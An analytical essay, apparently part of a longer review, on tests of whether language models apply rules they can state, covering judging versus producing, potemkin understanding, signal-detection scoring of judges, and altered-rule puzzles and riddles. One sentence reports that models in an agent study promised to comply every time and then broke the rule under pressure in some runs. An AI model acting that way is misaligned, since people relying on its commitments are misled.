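In the brick tests and puzzles, the prompt supplied the rules. A tester can instead ask a model to state a rule in its own words, then check whether it can recognise violations and produce something that obeys the rule. Most people expect these abilities to occur together. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it then correctly said that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. Earlier researchers had mostly compared only two abilities, producing an answer and judging one.

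### Producing against judging, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's judgement agrees with its own answer. If the model were only asked whether its answer is correct, one that always replied "correct" would score as perfectly consistent. To prevent this, some tasks had the model produce both right and deliberately wrong answers, and others put its answer beside an alternative, in random order. A constant reply then scores about 50%.

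GPT-4's consistency averaged 75.8% over five tasks, with 95% on trivia questions but only 52% on writing in the voice of a persona that disagrees with the assignment. A model that writes 7 + 8 = 16 and then approves it is consistent but wrong. Still, when Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent pairs of answers and judgements, its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and both its answers and its judgements became more accurate.

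*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) adds a comparison with people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers for 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article, and crowd workers marked them. The models also had to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. The human baseline matters because testers can make picking harder by changing the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the right news summary every time when the wrong options were unrelated, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high. A judge that relied on resemblance would be expected to show this pattern, though GPT-4 also struggled most when the options were long.

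Many developers were meanwhile relying on models to check their own work, usually arguing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this would help a model that mostly retrieves likely answers. They had GPT-4 propose solutions and judge them in separate queries, for up to 15 rounds. In graph colouring, where no two linked points may share a colour, self-checking cut the share of correct solutions from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, it raised the share from 40% to 55%. When a reliable program checked the solutions instead, the share rose to 38% in graph colouring and up to 87% in Blocksworld.

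The program's feedback often made little difference. On colouring, GPT-4 scored 40% when it was given each question 15 times without feedback and the program picked out any correct answer. Feedback mattered more in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 scored 87% with it and 68% without it. As a judge, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 72.4%, but self-checking failed on colouring mainly because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions.

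### How to score a judge

Accuracy hides this sort of failure because it combines two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of valid objects the judge accepts. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of invalid objects it accepts. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of *H* and 1 − *F*. A judge that always answers "valid" has *H* = *F* = 100% and scores 50%. One that accepts 90% of valid objects and 40% of invalid ones scores (90 + 60)/2 = 75%.

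Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell objects apart from its general readiness to accept. Suppose each object gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is valid. The amounts for valid and invalid objects form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the judge accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

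*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.4) = −0.25. The judge in the example therefore has a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5, and a *c* of about −0.5, which is negative because the judge is lenient. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would score 78% instead of 75%. A strict judge that accepts 60% of valid objects and 10% of invalid ones has the same *d′* and also scores 75%.

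The formulas lead to a very different assessment of GPT-4's judgements of puzzle solutions than the accuracy figures do. The last three columns are calculated from Stechly and colleagues' counts.

| Puzzle | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Accuracy | Always answering "invalid" | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 87% | 75% | 2.1 | +0.2 |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 82% | 69% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
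| Blocksworld with disguised names | 3% | 0.5% | 80% | 79% | 0.7 | +2.2 |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 72% | 76% | −0.2 | +1.6 |

(The published accuracy for ordinary Blocksworld is 71.8%, but the published error counts imply 82.4%.)

On graph colouring, GPT-4 did worse than a judge that rejects everything, and it could not measurably distinguish valid colourings from invalid ones. On disguised Blocksworld, it accepted only five of 500 plans, so the *d′* of 0.7 is a very rough estimate. In the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated an expression correctly and then misjudged it. Of the expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

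Models can also be biased toward accepting. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would score by always answering "valid".

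Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out by rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.07. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a *d′* of about 1.08, so Gemini was stricter than such a judge but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

These errors distort a builder's score when a model replaces the checker. If 20% of a builder's constructions are valid, the judge in the worked example will accept 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct the score using *H* and *F*. The true rate is (accepted share − *F*)/(*H* − *F*), which here is (50 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 20%. But the tester needs some objects with known labels to estimate *H* and *F*.

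This depends on bias and sensitivity being separable in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests that on judgements of whether a text is AI-written. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. In the 14 comparisons where no condition produced such uniform answers, the criterion always shifted, while *d′* changed reliably in only three. So the theory seems to fit, and the wording of a prompt can make a judge more lenient or strict without changing its sensitivity.

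A model can also seem strict because it favors one answer word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant it was wise. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution came from a tendency to answer "No". Their items also come in matched pairs, like the nearly identical brick constructions suggested earlier. For example, a humidifier suits a dry room but not a damp one, so a model that relies only on what humidifiers do and ignores the room gets one of the two wrong. A brick test could also reverse the question, asking half the time whether a construction breaks a rule.

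### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined every concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. The models then judged whether examples were instances of a concept, produced an example under extra constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The failure rates on these tasks count only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

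Mancoridis and colleagues published rates of 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the error rate for judging so that 1 means chance level, but did not scale the other two. Judging therefore looks like the models' weakest skill, though it was their strongest. The table shows the actual error rates. Its last column comes from a separate test in which models judged their own examples.

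| Model | Wrong judgements | Failed examples | Failed edits | Disagreed with own example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
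| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% | |

The averages conceal large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Wrong judgements | Failed examples | Failed edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, models were much better at judging examples than at producing them. With psychological biases, they were better at producing examples. The marking probably explains part of this. A program checked the games exactly, and the prompts added numerical conditions, such as a table with a fixed number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing). For the biases, models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a particular bias, such as naive cynicism.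 A model could disagree with that vote without misunderstanding the term. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the Reddit posts.

The extra conditions make failed examples harder to interpret. A prompt might ask for a literary technique in a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". A model that left out "gravity" would fail even if it understood the technique. A prompt could also ask for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice in the two players' combined payoffs. That seems impossible, because each player in a symmetric game gets the same payoff as the other would in the same position, so every number appears at least twice. The right answer to that prompt would have been a refusal, much as it would be to a request for a construction of three bricks all in one layer. This problem affects at most one of the nine game theory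 concepts, so it can't account for a failure rate of 71%.

### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues also make a theoretical argument about why exams work for people and may not work for models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a small set of questions, called a keystone, can rule out every misunderstanding. If a person's interpretation agrees with *f\** on every question in the keystone, it must be *f\**.

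Suppose people misread the rule that squares must form one linked whole in only two ways. Some think it's enough for each square to touch another, and some count corners as links. A teacher can then test understanding with two invalid items: two separate pairs of squares, and two squares that meet only at a corner. Any person who rejects both understands the rule. But a model might interpret the rule in a way no person would, such as "reject anything with fewer than five squares". It would correctly reject both items, but it would also reject a valid row of three squares. Mancoridis and colleagues call an error like this a potemkin.

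They conclude that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the ways people do. The formal result is weaker, because it shows that such exams are valid if people and models have the same set of possible interpretations, but not that they are invalid otherwise. For example, no person would misunderstand by accepting everything, yet the teacher's two items catch a model that does. The exam fails only if some wrong interpretation that a model might hold gives the right answer to every question. That is a reasonable concern, and experiments are needed to settle whether it happens.

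The experiment treats a correct definition as the keystone, and critics have mostly objected to this choice. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. It also objects that the study has no human baseline and that doubling inflates the rates. The objections about definitions and the missing baseline are good ones. The objection about doubling applies to the judging figures, but the post also halves the figures for producing and editing, which had not been doubled.

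Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a further analysis, they credited a model with the keystone only if it gave the correct definition and made several correct judgements, and then tested it on ten more questions. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But if a model had to get all ten right, the standard was severe, because someone who judges correctly 95% of the time would meet it in only about 60% of attempts (0.95^10).

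This points to a deeper problem with the framework, which leaves no room for slips. A person who understands haiku but miscounts the syllables once has given a verdict that differs from *f\**, so a strict reading of the definition would make that person's understanding a potemkin too. Under the framework, people with the right interpretation always apply it correctly, so it can't distinguish a lack of competence from an imperfect performance.

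### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could fail because it consistently applies a wrong version of a concept, or because it applies no consistent version at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judge in separate queries whether each one was an example. The models' judgments contradicted their original answers 11% of the time. The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as mistaken ones.

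The first table above doesn't fit that explanation well. If incoherence caused the failures, the more coherent models should have failed less. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with itself in 31% of cases and produced the fewest faulty examples, while DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself in only 2% and failed more than half its edits.

In game theory, Claude disagreed with 52% of its own examples, although it judged other people's examples correctly 79% of the time. A judge that gives every item the same answer would disagree with exactly half of a set like this, so Claude may have labelled nearly all its own games the same way because of something in the format. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show whether it did.

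On this test, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were inconsistent in about 2% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. These models are now several generations old, and the newer evidence on the gap between knowing a rule and following it comes from other tasks.

In a second automatic test, each model answered a question from a standard exam, wrote five related questions, answered those and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had inserted a subtle error. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to 0.62 and describe as a lower bound on potemkins. The figure is a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, because it leaves out wrong answers that the model also grades as correct. But the grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was completely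 correct. A strict grader will reject some good answers, and those rejections may reflect the grading criterion rather than the model's grasp of the subject.

### Missing knowledge or faulty execution

Researchers studying agents call this the knowing-doing gap. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model can write a correct program for a problem and then fail to follow its steps when solving the problem itself. Passing the program to an interpreter avoids the failure. In such cases the model could state the rule precisely, so the fault must lie in carrying it out.

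A model may also work out the right action and then fail to take it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test for this kind of failure. Gemma 2 27B chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, using a formula that adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried. The test compares the values in the model's chain of thought with the correct ones, then records whether the model picks the option with the highest value. If the model calculates correctly but instead picks the option that has given the best rewards so far, faulty arithmetic can't be the reason, and the failure is consistent with pattern matching, which predicts that a familiar habit will override a stated rule.

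A model can describe a correct strategy without following it, and can also follow one without describing it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests models in a market game in which sellers choose where to locate. It reports that GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. Under its best prompt, the newer GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out in the same percentage, and the study concludes that this model's gap between describing and acting had closed. But the study's case-by-case figure shows that in 14.8% of cases the model described the right strategy and didn't follow it. Since the totals are equal, it must also have acted correctly without describing the strategy correctly in another 14.8%, so the equal totals don't show that the model acted on what it wrote.

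When a change of prompt restores performance, the model must already have had the knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with questions about what that character will do, or whether the character's action is reasonable. Models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second kind, and prompting recovered part of the difference.

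Evidence from inside a model is harder to weigh. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper describes the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two numbers measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous case ranks above a random harmless one, whatever the threshold, while the 45.1% is a hit rate, which depends on where the threshold is set. If the bell-curve model holds, an AUROC of 98.2% corresponds to a *d′* of about 3. At that sensitivity, a threshold strict enough to allow only about one false alarm per thousand harmless cases would also flag 45% of dangerous ones, so a strict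 threshold could produce the whole gap. Alternatively, the model may not use the information that the classifier found.

A gap between judging and producing can even arise without any error. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, note that a model asked for a noble gas will write "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though it may accept both. Oganesson's low probability reflects how rarely people mention it, not a belief that it is wrong. They correct for this by also measuring how likely each answer is when the prompt requests an incorrect one:

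corrected score = log *P*(answer | correct one requested) − log *P*(answer | incorrect one requested)

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.004 for helium, and 0.001 and 0.00001 for oganesson. Both ratios are 100, so the corrected scores are equal. The correction assumes that a word's familiarity raises its probability by the same factor under both requests, which is only roughly true.

Some of the gap is still a real failure to obey. One prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a higher probability to a short, generic email with too few placeholders than to one that met the condition, although when judging the two, it preferred the one that met the condition. Training the model to rank its answers as its own judgements do, after the correction, gave a correlation between its rankings and judgements up to 27 points higher than the best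 earlier training method.

A promise to follow a rule is weaker evidence than a correct explanation of it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models strongly committed to complying every time, then broke the rule under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models always promised, their promises could not help predict which runs would break the rule.

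### How people compare

These gaps don't show that models differ from people unless people take the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from selected examples that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid the models' mistakes, but they didn't measure this. *The Generative AI Paradox* measured human scores for picking answers, but assumes that people would answer questions about their own text almost perfectly.

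Beger and colleagues came close to a direct comparison with their coloured-grid puzzles. When given the puzzles as pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them and produced the right grid for 5.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 14.4% and 6.9%. People produced the right grid for 73%, but the researchers had no record of the rules behind people's wrong answers, so it is unknown how often a person saw the rule and then filled in the grid wrongly.

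People can fail to apply what they know. Nearly everyone who gave a wrong answer to the stew version of Studdiford and Lupyan's stove puzzle could presumably have explained that a stove heats only what is on it.

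## Changing the rule or its wording

People got the stew puzzle wrong because they relied on where stew usually is, on the stove, rather than on what the puzzle stated. Testers can create the same conflict for models by keeping a task's appearance, changing its rule, and checking whether the answers change to match. A model that follows the rule should then answer differently from one that matches patterns, so this design separates the two more directly than tests that ask models to build or judge something under ordinary rules.

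*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) made the design well known. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models of the time ordinary tasks under unusual assumptions, such as adding numbers in base 9 or reading programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. The models got some answers right but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions.

### Addition in base 9

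Base 9 has no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. When adding 27 and 35 in base 9, the units sum to twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The units digit is therefore 3, and the carried 1 makes the next digit 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who added in base 10 would answer 62.

Knowing the habitual wrong answer in advance helps distinguish it from other errors. A model that reverts to base 10 should produce 62, while one that slips during a base-9 calculation could produce almost anything. However, some sums have the same answer in both bases. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both because neither column reaches nine. This is true of about 24% of all pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that always added in base 10 would still score about 24%.

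A model might also fail because it doesn't know what base 9 is. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easy question that a model should get right only if it has understood the altered rule. For base 9, a tester could ask which number comes after 18, and the correct answer is 20. If a model answers 19, its wrong additions aren't evidence of habit.

Passing the check rules out a misunderstanding, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Someone who remembers that 7 + 5 = 12 has to convert the 12 to 13, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Even people who understand base 9 add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10. Both hypotheses therefore predict a lower score, and to tell them apart the tester needs to look at which wrong answers the model gave or find an altered rule that adds no work.

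Valmeekam and colleagues reworded the rules of Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle from the previous section. They replaced words such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "overcome", but kept what each action requires and does the same. The new words would make no difference to a conventional planning program, but GPT-4 solved far fewer of the reworded puzzles. This shows that it had been relying on what the words usually mean. It doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored the rules when the words were familiar, and a person who could no longer picture a stack of blocks would struggle too.

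### Football in which misses score

Albright and colleagues avoided most of the added difficulty in their football test because counting misses takes no more work than counting hits. They asked each of 14 models 100 questions per rule. The table gives the average scores for five cheaper models, seven more expensive ones and two reasoning models.

| Rule | Usual winner still wins? | Cheaper | More expensive | Reasoning |
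| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scoring | Yes | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Hits earn ice cream, not points | Yes | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | Yes | 98.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | No | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Misses score | No | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Misses score, and teams shoot a net at a ball | No | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

The ice cream and the flying net are controls that make the scene strange without changing who wins. They barely lower the models' scores, so strangeness alone doesn't explain why scores drop when misses count.

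On average, the models did much better under "lowest score wins" than under "misses score". Both rules reverse the result, so a model that named whoever would have won under the usual rules would do equally badly under each. Any habit the models had therefore seems to have affected how they scored each shot more than how they picked the winner. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, getting 100% when misses scored and 78% when the lowest score won.

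Gemma 2 27B's score fell the most, from 81% under ordinary scoring to 48% when misses scored. A model that ignored the change would score about 25%, so the fall is consistent with Gemma using the ordinary rule in about 60% of matches, but miscounting could produce the same score. Albright and colleagues found that models were less certain of their words when they answered wrongly, but concede that this doesn't establish a bias towards real-world habits. Counting how many wrong answers named the ordinary winner would have been a better test.

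They also report that adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered scores, even for the reasoning models, and suggest that examples may interfere with following the rule. However, they drew the questions for this version from the half that models most often got wrong. Scores also fell under ordinary scoring, from 93.7% to 75.3% for the more expensive models, so harder questions may explain much of the change.

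The perfect scores are good evidence that the reasoning models follow the rule, at least when the prompt states it in full and applying it takes ten short steps.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Models do much worse when the altered text closely resembles a famous puzzle. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each as little as possible to make its answer obvious. Because the edited puzzles are easier than the originals, added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

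One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if they initially differ by a multiple of three. No two of these counts do, so the answer is no. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer becomes yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

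GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals and 20% of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%, and OpenAI's o3 solved 88% and 74%. Malek and colleagues also checked the solutions for leftovers from the original puzzle, such as an assumption that no longer applied. They found leftovers in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 solutions by o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model. In 22 cases, o1 answered incorrectly by giving almost exactly the solution to the original.

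Reusing part of the original puzzle's solution did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument about multiples of three, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered yes. Malek and colleagues count this solution as incorrect because it never shows how the chameleons reach a single colour. But o1 had applied a remembered method to the new numbers, which is neither reciting the old solution nor finding the obvious one.

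A trivial puzzle could still be harder than it looks, so the researchers added another control. They had models rewrite the stories of 64 trivial puzzles while keeping the logic, then checked the results by hand. In one rewrite, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet.

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version with a new story |
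| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison, including the five shown here, did better with the new story. The logic was the same, so the resemblance to the famous text must have caused some of the errors. For o3, the improvement was about three puzzles, which could be luck.

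The same table shows that resemblance explains only part of the failures. GPT-4o failed 67% of the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording and still failed 48% with the new story. For each of the five models, the new story removed less than a third of the failures. A model might have recognised the chameleon puzzle even when it was retold with football fans. The marking or the choice of puzzles may also have lowered the scores, since most models scored lower on the originals here than on the full set.

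### Riddles without a trick

Newer models make the same kind of mistake when they have to answer quickly. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 popular riddles with versions that contain no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The question is how this is possible, and the answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, but the question is the same.

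Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle well, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores, so this is strong evidence that memorization caused some of the errors.

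A model that responded only to the look of a riddle would give trick answers equally often in both versions. The models gave a trick answer to 83% of the real riddles and 50% of the altered ones, so the content did affect them. People adapted more, giving trick answers to 63% and 12%. But part of their advantage on the altered riddles comes from a habit of taking questions literally, which works well on those riddles even for someone who doesn't notice that anything has changed.

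The models answered without a chain of thought and gave a one-sentence explanation, so the scores don't measure how they would do if they could reconsider. A few items are also awkward without the trick, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?" In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the expected answer is four people, but three people could also have one each and leave one over.

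Fascendini and colleagues dealt with this by accepting any logically valid answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, a similar test with 149 altered puzzles, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote puzzles to exclude any valid but unintended answers that models found.

### Reasoning models that correct the question

More time to think can make a model worse at following a changed rule. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered mathematics problems and famous puzzles, then tested several models with their thinking mode on and off. In one puzzle about the growth of a rabbit population, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci numbers, the answer to the well-known version.

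To separate this from careless reading, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took the altered condition into account. The last two columns of the table include only the answers that did.

| Model | Puzzles solved, thinking off | Thinking on | Solved if noticed, thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 74% | 38% |
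| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 70% | 69% |

With thinking on, the Qwen models identified the altered condition over 96% of the time but then usually dismissed it as they kept reasoning. The models got the same questions with thinking on and off, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way, so long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. How a developer trains a model to reason probably matters. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

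Limiting how long a model thinks is a poor remedy. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%.

When a famous puzzle contains one odd word that makes it pointless, a model might reasonably assume a typing error and answer the question the person probably meant. Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding hints to the model's response, for example that the problem contained no errors. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered competition problems only to 43%. In another puzzle, the prompt states that this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model treated that sentence as a typo too, although a whole sentence like that is unlikely to be accidental.

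These results conflict less with the perfect football scores than they seem to. The football prompt sets out a complete rule for a game with no famous solution, so a model can revert only to a general idea of how football works. An altered puzzle shares nearly all its words with a text whose answer is well known. Reversion seems to depend more on recognising a particular text than on how strange the rule is. A tester could check this by writing the altered football rule into a famous puzzle about a match, if one exists, or by inventing puzzles with the same logic as the famous ones and training a model on some of them.

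### Seeing odd text and being told to use it

Another weakness of altered-rule tests is that a prompt describing a strange rule also contains strange words, and models tend to repeat words they have just read. An answer might therefore appear to follow the rule only because the model is repeating the prompt. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a 2026 study, uses invented languages to separate following the rule from repeating the prompt.

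In its simplest experiment, a model writes a story of about 20 sentences under one of three prompts. The first asks for an ordinary English story. The second also asks for an ordinary story but includes a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. The third presents the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. If seeing the list were enough to make a model use the rare pairs, the second and third prompts would produce stories with equal shares of them. The table gives the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median story. The figures for Llama and for Qwen without thinking include any commentary the models added around the story.

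| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | List to be used as a language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, thinking on | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen, thinking off | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Except for Llama, the models used the list heavily when told to and hardly at all otherwise. Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, wrote stories under the last two prompts that were too similar to tell apart statistically. A perfect rule follower would ignore a list it had no reason to use, but merely showing the list detectably affected every model.

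A model can pass this test by copying items from the list, which requires understanding what the list is for but little skill in applying rules. In a more demanding experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt stressed that the added verb must be unrelated in meaning. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings, so a model matching familiar text would tend to choose a related verb. All five models chose less closely related verbs under the second prompt.

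In the hardest experiment, models translate between invented systems with about 15 rules. For instance, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in the other. Every model came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. When the target language consisted of digits and punctuation marks, only Qwen with thinking on still did well. Its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The unfamiliar symbols may have caused the drop, but this version also had about two more rules, and adding rules lowers scores by itself, as the next section describes.

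The study refutes the claim that models only reproduce which words and letters tend to occur together. It provides less evidence about the more moderate claim that familiar patterns interfere with stated rules, though the small effect of merely showing the list supports that claim. The football test could easily use the same design, with a prompt that mentions that misses score in some other game and then asks who won under ordinary scoring.

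### The same instruction in other words

A tester can also reword the rule without changing its meaning. A model that follows the rule should then succeed just as often, as long as the new wording is equally clear.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 541 instructions with constraints a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and on nine close variants of each. Three variants rephrase the instruction, three add a harmless extra request, and three change a detail of the task or the constraint. A model gets credit for an instruction only if it satisfies all ten versions. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original instructions but got credit for only 78.4%.

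Random failures would cause a drop even if wording had no effect on the model. If GPT-5 had an independent 4.1% chance of failing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). Its actual score is higher, so its failures were concentrated in particular instructions. To measure the effect of wording, a tester would have to run the identical instruction ten times and compare the results with those from the ten versions.

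Some of the variants are also harder than the originals. For a blog post, "around 450 words" is a tighter requirement than "at least 400 words". GPT-5 did best on the rephrased versions, where the constraint stayed the same. It passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra request and 88.7% for those with a changed detail.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers avoids the problem of difficulty. They varied the word limit in 48 instructions in steps of ten and gave them to a small model, Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures. Any text that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the looser limit can't be harder to obey. Either the model reacted to the number itself or its success varied from one attempt to the next.

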